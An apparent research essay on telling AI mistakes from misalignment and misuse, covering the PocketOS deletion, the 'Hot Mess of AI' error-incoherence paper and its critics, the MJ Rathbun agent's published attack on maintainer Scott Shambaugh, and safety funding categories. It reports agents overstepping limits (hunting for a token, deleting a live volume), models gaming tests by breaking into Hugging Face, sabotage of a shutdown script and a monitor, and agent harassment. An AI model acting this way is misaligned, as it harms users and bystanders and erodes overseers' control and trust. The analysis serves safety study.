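This argument is more convincing for some of the agent's steps at PocketOS than for others. An agent that is able to leave a file alone may still be unable to tell which files matter. The agent was wrong about the volume, and a more capable model might have worked out that live systems used it. The essay acknowledges that an agent may sincerely try to help and still not understand that the user wants to keep certain files, which is closer to inability than to a wrong goal. But a lack of knowledge isn't needed to explain why the agent searched for a token. It had hit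 an obstacle and could have stopped, but it looked for a way around instead.

Greater ability can make that habit more dangerous. A weak agent might have given up at the credential mismatch because it couldn't have found the token or written the command to Railway. A stronger agent finds more ways around obstacles, which does no harm if it has also learned to check before it deletes. Otherwise, it will probably make fewer wrong guesses but have more opportunities to act on them. The wiped database in July shows that a newer model can still confuse live and test systems, but not whether such errors are becoming more or less common.

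One reader of the essay objected that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, then ordinary buggy software is misaligned too. The objection also applies to DeepMind's definition, because a model's poor judgement has causes in its training. Redwood Research likewise says that many of the failures it describes are not clearly problems of alignment rather than ability. Researchers could try to separate the two by showing a model the situation beforehand and asking whether it should delete the volume. If the model reliably answers no but deletes the volume when working alone, it has the ability it needs, and the fault lies in how it acts. It would also help to know whether the same error occurs consistently or only sometimes, which Anthropic has tried to measure.

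Under the definitions, the PocketOS deletion was a mistake to the extent that the agent lacked facts about the volume and the token, and misalignment to the extent that training had made it act without asking, which Anthropic would not endorse. The exposed token and Railway's instant deletion fall outside the four areas, as does the user error that Amazon blames for the Kiro interruption. Too little is known about Kiro's instructions to say whether Kiro's part was a mistake or misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering was the surest way to prevent both losses, through narrow permissions, approval by a second person and a delay before deletions become permanent. Alignment research could have stopped the PocketOS agent from looking for a token at all, which would matter most where those protections are missing. Misuse safeguards aimed at hostile users would not have prevented either loss.

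## An experiment that separates consistent errors from erratic ones

One deletion can't show whether an agent's errors are consistent or erratic. Running the agent many times on the same task gives a better idea. An agent pursuing a wrong goal should err in the same way each time, while an erratic agent should err differently on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They did the work in Anthropic's fellows programme, with co-authors at the company and elsewhere. The title comes from a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed that more intelligent beings and machines behave less coherently.

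### How the measure works

Suppose two agents should each order 10 boxes of paper, and each does the job four times.

| | Boxes ordered | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 13, 11, 13, 11 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Second agent | 13, 9, 13, 9 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The total error is the average squared distance from 10, and it is 5 for both agents. Bias is the distance between an agent's average order and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between single orders and the agent's own average. The two parts always add up:

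expected error = bias² + variance

The first agent reliably orders too much, while the second sometimes orders too much and sometimes too little. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". To score a set of questions, they add up the variance on each question and divide by the total error. The score ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is. Because the score is a share, a model can make fewer errors than another and still be more incoherent.

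For programming tasks, they run a model's code against a set of tests, counting each as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of the runs, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance divided by the error is therefore p. A model that passes in 24 of 30 runs scores 0.8 on that test, and one that passes in 6 of 30 scores 0.2, although the variance is 0.16 in both cases.

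Multiple-choice answers need a different formula because there is no natural distance between options A and C. The error depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right option. Bias measures how far a kind of average of the model's predictions is from the right answer, and variance measures how far individual predictions are from that average.

### Models, tasks and results

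The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all current in summer 2025. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. The questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models also attempted 500 real programming problems from the SWE-bench collection and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On one question about being switched off, chosen as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 changed between the two possible answers on almost every run.

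The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

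By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself. Averaging several answers helped more. Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the researchers found that averaging a group of answers divided the variance by the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. An average of 32 answers would have about 3 percent of the original variance. An agent working on a live system can rarely use this method, because it can't undo actions such as deletions.

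The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On those questions, the errors of Gemma 3, another open family, also became more incoherent with size, but Llama 3's did not.

The researchers also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

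The paper also includes a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay, in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey had only 15 participants, including those who drew up the lists, so it is stronger evidence about people's opinions than about machines.

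### Industrial accidents and research priorities

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and to serve no stable goal. They expect some of these failures to resemble industrial accidents. In their summary for Anthropic's research blog, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

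The paper's main recommendation concerns bias, though it also asks for more attention to unpredictable accidents. It divides bias into two parts: the gap between what developers intended and what their training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the model does. The researchers expect the second gap and the variance to shrink towards zero as models improve, which would leave the first. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimizer that pursues a goal nobody trained into it.

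The reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful errors in the specified goal, so the data contain little of the kind of failure they want others to study. OpenAI's models may have provided an example of that failure when they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. They were purposefully trying to get a good score, which looks more like reward hacking than like a distracted plant operator's mistake.

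### What a consistent error proves

The paper drew quick criticism on the forum LessWrong, most of all from RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so all its errors count as coherent, even though it has no goal. One of the paper's researchers agreed with this point in the discussion under the post. RobertM objected that the measure can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. The smallest models in the optimizer experiment missed their target because they were too weak to reach it, and nobody would call that misalignment.

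*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports this objection with repeated runs of AI agents. Agents that always failed a task tended to take the same wrong path, which the paper treats as a sign of missing capability. Agents that sometimes succeeded varied most in the paths they took, and the paper attributes their failures to gradual drift away from a method they could follow.

High variance doesn't rule out a goal either. One commenter argued that predictable players lose games, which is why a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. RobertM also worried about a model that behaves well during tests and pursues its own aims later. The researcher replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of its behaviour overall, but the experiment can only measure what the model does while being tested.

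RobertM's other example was a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Nearly all its error is variance, but the tiny bias could still matter if the model were powerful enough. The researcher thought this was a much better position, since any wrong goal would at least change from run to run. They were partly addressing different questions, because the measure describes how much of the error is bias and how much is variance, while RobertM wanted to know how much harm the errors could do.

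### Erratic failures that come from training

*The Hot Mess of AI* associates variance with accidents and bias with misalignment, but training can cause both. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines three faults with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an important fact it read thousands of words earlier, never look for a fact it could have learned by asking one question, or have all the facts and weigh its values badly.

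To tell these apart, the post proposes taking a failed run and repeating the important fact just before the agent's decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of that fact. If it still fails, researchers would explicitly offer it a chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest that the problem lies in the agent's values. The post predicts that few would persist, but it reports no results.

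It traces the first two faults partly to training environments that allow retries, supply good background information and rarely punish a single careless step. An agent trained that way might check a dangerous command on some runs and not on others. Its errors would be erratic even though its training caused them.

### Later tests of the findings

The result on model size has held up worst. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the original paper's code on invented sets of nine answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum for incoherence, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125.

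This follows from the logarithmic formula. When each answer is a single letter, the formula's average puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and all of the error counts as variance, even if the model errs only once in a thousand runs. Across many questions, the score is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the number of wrong runs.

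The score can therefore rise just because a model improves. Suppose two models each answer ten questions 20 times. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets each of the others wrong twice. It has 110 wrong runs, of which 10 depart from its usual answer, so it scores about 0.09. The stronger model always gets the first five questions right and gets each of the others wrong once. All 5 of its wrong runs depart from its usual answer, so it scores 1, eleven times the weaker model's score, even though it changes its answer half as often.

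Graham and colleagues then applied four common measures of inconsistency to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three open families. RobertM had already complained that most of the paper's experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving as models got larger. The researcher who replied counted the experiments differently and claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

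The result on length is more reliable. Models were generally less accurate on questions that took longer, which would tend to lower the score, so the flaw in the formula doesn't easily explain why the score rose. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation: a short chain of reasoning may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one could justify several. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

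It is still unclear whether any of this applies to stronger models. The researcher who defended the paper argued that measured trends have often carried over from tiny models to large ones, and trusted such trends more than thought experiments. Another commenter answered that companies are training agents to stay on course for longer, so a trend from 2025 may not last. An older objection, from the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, is that a system's influence on the world matters more than its coherence.

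Limited evidence from newer models points towards consistency. Graham and colleagues asked 16 chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions that had high stakes or an obvious good answer, because even a sensible model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the choice doesn't matter. Another AI model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. The model fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Its harmful answers may therefore be weak evidence of how a model with one stable bad goal would behave.

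This was a test of short answers, with reasoning switched off or set low, so it doesn't contradict the finding about long tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) comes closer to agents' real work. Four models attempted 50 programming tasks five times each, and Claude's behaviour varied least between runs while Llama's varied most. On a subset of ten tasks, Claude solved 58 percent and Llama 4 percent. Greater ability went with greater consistency in this study, but it measured how much behaviour varied, not how much of the error came from that variation.

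The researchers changed how they present their work in response to the critics. One researcher conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that parts of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the blog summary has a new paragraph on limitations.

### What the method can settle about one incident

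*Why did my model do that?* gives the example of a company that catches its coding agent planting a bug in the software that monitors the agent. The agent might be scheming, or it might be confused or have made a mistake. The measure can't help if the company has only the original event. With one run, the average is that run, so the variance is zero and the formula counts the whole error as bias.

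The company could restore the system to its earlier state and run the agent again 30 times. If the agent planted the bug in 27 runs, error-incoherence would be 0.1, and if it did so in 3 runs, 0.9. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, error-incoherence is the share of runs without it. A bug in 27 runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run, and the company should expect more of them. But even if no bug appeared in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent. Hägele and colleagues warn that 30 runs give stable averages over many questions but not necessarily for a single one. The results may also be misleading if the agent notices that it is being tested, a problem that Anthropic acknowledges in its own audits.

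Even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't reveal the motive, because an ambiguous instruction can produce the same bad act repeatedly. Graham and colleagues recall an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but most of the sabotage disappeared when other researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. Changing the instructions revealed more about the cause than counting the failures had. *Model Incrimination* therefore starts an investigation by listing possible causes, and offers six test environments for practice. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations so far. That is a reason to investigate before accusing a model, although the next case could have a less benign explanation.

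Under the DeepMind definitions, consistent and erratic errors can each be either mistakes or misalignment. A model that tells the same joke at every funeral errs consistently, but the error is a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. An agent that skips a safety check on one run in ten is erratic, but its error is misalignment if it comes from training that its developer would not endorse. Robustness work, such as averaging answers where possible and checking risky actions before they happen, would do the most to prevent erratic errors. Alignment research would do more to prevent consistent errors caused by badly chosen rewards, and carelessness caused by training. Misuse safeguards would have prevented none of the errors in these experiments, because no user was trying to cause harm.

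## The software agent that published an attack on a programmer

Investigators can run an agent repeatedly to see whether it tends to do something harmful, but they first have to restore it to its earlier state. Outsiders can't do that for MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published an article in February 2026 attacking a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. The records that might explain the attack belong to the agent's operator, who has stayed anonymous.

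Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Strangers propose changes to the code, called pull requests, and the maintainers decide which to accept. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so matplotlib required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the code.

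MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent that can work unattended for days. OpenClaw works with any model, keeps its data on the user's machine, and has no central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026).

On February 10 the agent opened a pull request that replaced a numerical function with a faster equivalent. A cached copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* lists speed gains of 24 and 36 percent. The agent took those figures from Shambaugh's description of the task. He had spent longer on the description than the change would have taken him, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The blogger Willison confirms that the task carried the label "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and the task was meant for people. The maintainers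 later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice. "It's insecurity, plain and simple," the agent wrote. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

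About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He called the article defamatory at the time, but in March he told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that it wasn't libellous because the untrue parts did no material damage to his reputation.

### What the operator admitted and denied

The operator published a statement on the agent's blog in mid-February. Shambaugh quotes it at length, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives the same account. The operator admitted setting up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to blog often about its work and manage its own schedule. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like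 "you respond, dont ask me". They also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and said they didn't know why the agent had written it. Shambaugh quotes part of the denial as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the surrounding clauses are denials. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

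They also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. An OpenClaw agent reads this file at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it read "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file contained no jailbreak or instruction to harm anyone.

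It isn't clear who wrote all of this. OpenClaw's default file includes text inviting the agent to revise it, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake more likely from a person than a language model, so the operator probably wrote at least that part. The agent had posted a matching copy of the file on its blog, without the last few lines, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could post there too.

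### How far the act was the agent's own

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night, a personality file that fits the behaviour, an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator's anonymity and six-day delay, and no record of their messages |
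| A person posed as an AI agent | 5% | No known earlier attack of this kind, and an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The best evidence for the first explanation is the account's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in. No person could have done all of this by hand. But the article took up only an hour or two of that time, and the operator could have typed an order in a few seconds. The activity log does not include the operator's instructions to the agent. Shambaugh accepted in his interview with Weiss that somebody could have steered the agent part of the time, though he still found the operator's account "more probable than not".

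Others were more doubtful. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that the information then public did not rule out a human pretending to be an AI. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) includes the word "Allegedly" in the incident's title.

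Some readers of Shambaugh's blog suspected that the operator was behind the article. One thought its tone differed too much from the agent's other posts, and imagined an operator who identified with the character and took the rejection personally. Another disputed Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article. This reader argued that a person who wanted one would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, not a smear. The objection is a good one, because an attack ordered that way could also have left no sign of a jailbreak.

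Shambaugh's 75 percent is a reasonable judgement rather than a calculation, and it relies heavily on a statement by someone with a motive to play down their part. He argues that the answer matters little to the public because harassment has become easy either way. That is true for potential victims, but the answer matters more to anyone choosing a remedy, because screening users would not prevent an attack that no user requested.

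### An operator who did not ask for the harm

If the operator's statement is true, the article was not misuse, because the operator did not intend to harm anyone. The operator also had not clearly forbidden the harm. "Don't be an asshole" arguably ruled out a personal attack, but in the same file the operator told the agent not to stand down when it was right, and left it to reconcile the two instructions.

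Carelessness of this kind is negligent when a person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen, and reckless when they see the risk and take it anyway. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking, so they knew it might misbehave. They took no similar precaution to protect other people. But they had reasoned that, at worst, maintainers could close a pull request and block the account, which suggests that a public attack hadn't occurred to them. On this evidence, they were negligent before the article appeared and reckless during the six days after it, when they knew what the agent could do.

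The model's developer had no part in the deployment, and the operator's statement doesn't identify which model wrote the article. DeepMind's definitions depend on the developer's intent, so they are hard to apply here. Commercial developers generally prohibit harassment, but the maker of an open model may have no such rule and can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Switching between companies also weakened any account monitoring, because each company saw only part of the agent's work.

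Shambaugh had not chosen to use the agent, and blocking it from matplotlib would not have removed an article on its blog. He told Weiss that he would have needed a subpoena for GitHub, and then probably another for an email provider, to find the operator. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that everything from the pull request to the published attack happened too fast for human oversight. That is true only if oversight means a person watching and trying to step in. The agent's speed would not have mattered if the operator had required it to get approval before posting about a named person.

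### Reckless use, a misaligned model, or both

| Reading | Evidence for it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless use: the model played the part it was given | The combative file and the instruction not to ask | The same model attacks as often with OpenClaw's default file |
| Misaligned model: it should have behaved decently in any such part | Nobody is known to have asked for an attack, and the file told it not to be offensive | A message from the operator ordering the attack |
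| Both: the file made an attack likely and the model went along | All of the above | Changing either the file or the model makes no difference |

Shambaugh's comments to Weiss support the first reading. He didn't think the agent had gone far "outside the rails", because a language model plays a role consistently, and the internet is full of opinionated people who lash out when rejected. His explanation resembles the persona explanation for the models trained on insecure code, except that here a page of plain English suggested the character.

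But the role doesn't fully explain the article. A blunt, stubborn programmer can protest against a decision without speculating about the reviewer's insecurities, and a well-aligned model should be able to play that programmer. Unlike the harm from the joke at the funeral, this harm did not depend on anything hidden from the model. The agent openly described the tactic in its second post, writing that "Research is weaponizable". The personality file was part of the model's input, so it can't count as an extrinsic reason. By DeepMind's test, that points to misalignment, provided the developer would not endorse the behaviour.

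The third reading is the most plausible if the operator's statement is true. DeepMind's areas would record only the model's half of it.

### The logs and reruns that would tell them apart

The most useful record would be the operator's messages between the closing of the pull request and the publication of the article. An order to retaliate would show that the operator directed the attack, and a complete log without one would nearly rule that out. The personality file's edit history, which Shambaugh asked for, would show whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down". Investigators would also need to know which model was running and what text was in its context.

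OpenClaw stores its data locally, so the operator probably has all of these and could alter them before releasing them. The companies that supplied the models might have copies of some requests to compare with what the operator releases. The agent's own account is little help. It wrote on GitHub that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but only after the incident. It also wrote that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying much on the comment.

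With the right records, engineers could restore the agent to the moment after Shambaugh closed its request and run it 100 times with its own file and 100 times with OpenClaw's default one. If it attacked him in 40 runs with its own file and none with the default, the file would be the main cause. If it attacked him in 40 runs with each, the model would be the more likely cause. The engineers should then give the same file to other models. If those models complained politely, the first model's training would be part of the cause, even if the file had triggered the attack.

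If none of the reruns produced an attack, the result would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the operator had ordered the article, or only that such attacks are rare. Suppose an agent like this one attacks after one rejection in 10,000. A hundred reruns would then have a 99 percent chance of producing no attacks, but 100,000 rejections would produce about ten. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of computers, and the public heard about this agent because it was the one that misbehaved.

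The reruns would also need copies of the web pages as they were in February. According to a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, visitors have since filled the agent's GitHub pages with prompt injections and a string that makes Claude refuse to continue.

Other cases will probably raise the same problem. In November Matias (2026) asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and expected both directed and unintentional cases to become more common. A collection sorted by cause would need an "unknown" category, and without the operator's logs this case would belong in it.

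If the operator's statement is true, the attack on Shambaugh was misalignment under the DeepMind definitions, assuming the model's developer would not endorse it. The operator's recklessness would then fall outside the four areas. If the operator ordered the article, it was misuse, and also misalignment if the model recognized the harm. The surest way to prevent an unordered attack would have been ordinary safety engineering that held posts about named people until a human approved them. Alignment research could help models stay decent while playing an abrasive character, which matters most when an operator skips human approval. Misuse safeguards would have helped only if the operator had ordered the attack, and switching between several companies' models would have made those safeguards less effective.

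## How each placement moves credit and funding

The attack on Scott Shambaugh is a reason to spend more on misuse safeguards if the operator ordered it, and on alignment research if not. But funders rarely decide case by case. They publish calls for proposals under headings chosen in advance, and those headings affect who can apply and which field gets credit for the results.

### Jailbreaks and misalignment under one heading

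In early 2025, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five rough, overlapping clusters. "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" was one of the areas Open Philanthropy was most eager to fund.

The guide to these areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains why the two belong together. Some researchers use jailbreaks to make agents pursue goals that the developer tried to block. Others look for ordinary inputs on which a model misbehaves without being asked. Both are looking for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, so both provide evidence of how well developers can teach a model rules. This is close to Sam Marks's view that a jailbreak is a failure of alignment.

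Open Philanthropy cared more about work on misbehaviour that arises when nobody is trying to cause it, which it called safety, than about work on what an attacker can achieve, which it called security. It was also more interested in whether a model obeys rules it learned in training than in whether it obeys rules in its prompt, the usual subject of research on prompt injection.

Proposals under this heading also had to concern "competent" violations, in which a model pursues a bad goal over several steps or in several versions of a situation. That ruled out hallucinations, misunderstandings and agents that get "derailed in pursuit of some benign goal". Open Philanthropy expected such failures to fade as models improve, which is also one of DeepMind's reasons for setting mistakes aside. A study of the PocketOS deletion might well have failed this test because the agent was trying to fix a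 login problem, though one on why agents keep looking for other people's credentials would have had a better chance.

Several other areas in the call serve both purposes. One is unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. The same technique could prevent misuse by removing knowledge of virology, so that the model can't help a terrorist, or prevent misalignment by removing knowledge of how companies monitor their models, so that the model can't evade the monitoring. Another is research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A backdoor can represent an attacker's tampering or a bad disposition that arose by itself.

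Even a full list of the grants would therefore not give separate totals for misuse and misalignment, because someone would still have to sort the projects by motive. The call's main stated motive is the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, so one analyst could reasonably count all the money as misalignment spending, while another could count the jailbreak research as misuse spending.

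### The UK's safeguards and alignment programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research, separates misuse from misalignment more clearly in its staffing. According to its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the Safeguards Analysis team works against misuse, while the Control and Alignment teams work against loss of control. The safeguards team also covers attacks by third parties, including prompt injection and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). An email with hidden instructions, which is a form of prompt injection, therefore goes to the misuse team, although DeepMind's definition of misuse, read literally, excludes it.

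The institute does not divide its grants in the same way. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, has four priorities, which UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists as control, alignment, resilience and safeguards against misuse. All four share one budget, which SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts at £5 million.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with over £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The department announced a second round for that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*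 now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

This money is clearly for misalignment, but not all of it is for alignment research in the narrow sense. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two challenges for applicants: designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and stopping systems from carrying out such actions even if they attempt them. A project on the second challenge could succeed without improving a model's aims.

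### Calls and grants in 2026

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out what Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, wanted to fund that year. It uses misalignment as a "unifying lens" and includes sycophancy, the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning, and failures under hostile inputs. It excludes jailbreak searches that don't contribute to the basic science of robustness, and all safeguards such as classifiers.

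A researcher studying why a model recognizes a harmful request and still complies could therefore apply, but one building a better classifier could not, even though a classifier closed the Claude Fable 5 bypass. Schmidt Sciences may still consider classifiers useful, since companies have commercial reasons to build them without its funding. Anthropic, for example, had moved staff to safeguards before releasing Fable 5. But a jailbreak project's chances of funding could depend on whether the applicant presents it as science or as defence.

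In August the AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers credits for its model-training service. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines, 2026) suggests research on how to help defenders more than attackers and on how alignment fails, both under one programme.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has a much broader category called AI resilience. It covers model safety, the protection of young users, and biological threats, whether natural or AI-enabled, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The same budget could fund both a study of chatbots that flatter teenagers and preparations for a natural epidemic. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but that also covers medical research, employment and community programmes.

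One very large grant from Coefficient Giving is clearly for alignment research. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

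Some of Coefficient Giving's spending against AI misuse is in its biosecurity budget rather than its AI safety budget. Its biosecurity team launched a funding call in 2026 that mentions the danger of AI helping people make biological weapons, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists reducing risks from AI and biotechnology among the work it covers. Counting only the AI safety grants would therefore understate how much the funder spends against misuse.

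The European Commission divided a 2025 contract for help with assessing AI models by subject. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has separate lots for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and broader social risks. A sixth lot pays for tools to evaluate agents. The contract totals €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

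FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes that work as preventing misuse. The hacking lot is harder to place. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was both offensive hacking and a loss of control, so it would be relevant to two of the lots.

| Programme | Amount | Separate amounts for misuse and misalignment? |
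|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million planned over five months | No, several areas serve both |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5 million, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | No, four priorities share the fund |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Yes, all for misalignment |
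| Resolution, grant from Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Yes, all for alignment research |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million or from $1 million to over $5 million per project | No, but mostly misalignment |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 call | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion for all its areas | No |
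| European Commission tender, 2025 | €9.08 million | Only in part, because the lots follow subjects |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading because some are plans and others are awards, and some money could be counted twice. For example, Schmidt Sciences runs its own call but also supports the Alignment Project. Resolution plans to pass a small part of its grant to other researchers, who may report it as their own income.

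The funders' documents show that headings affect eligibility, but not that any funder gave an area more money because of how that funder classified jailbreaks. An invented example can show how large such an effect could be.

### The same forecast with two different budgets

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide between work on misuse and work on misalignment, in proportion to the harm it expects from each. Its two advisers both forecast 100 units of harm in total, but they disagree about which cases count as misuse and which as misalignment. The numbers are invented.

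| Kind of case | Expected harm | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear misuse | 40 | Misuse | Misuse |
| Clear misalignment | 30 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Jailbreaks | 15 | Misuse | Misalignment |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | 10 | Left out | Misalignment |
| Harm sanctioned by customer and developer | 5 | Left out | Misuse |
| Misalignment's share | | 30 of 85, or 35% | 55 of 100, or 55% |

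Misalignment gets about $3.5 million under the first scheme and $5.5 million under the second, although either way the advisers expect the same events, in the same numbers, with the same victims.

Jailbreaks account for most of the difference. If the first adviser moved only the jailbreaks to misalignment, the misalignment share would rise from 35 to 53 percent. Including the agents that exceed their instructions would raise it to 58 percent. Counting sanctioned harm as misuse would then lower it to 55 percent, because the total grows while the amount counted as misalignment stays the same.

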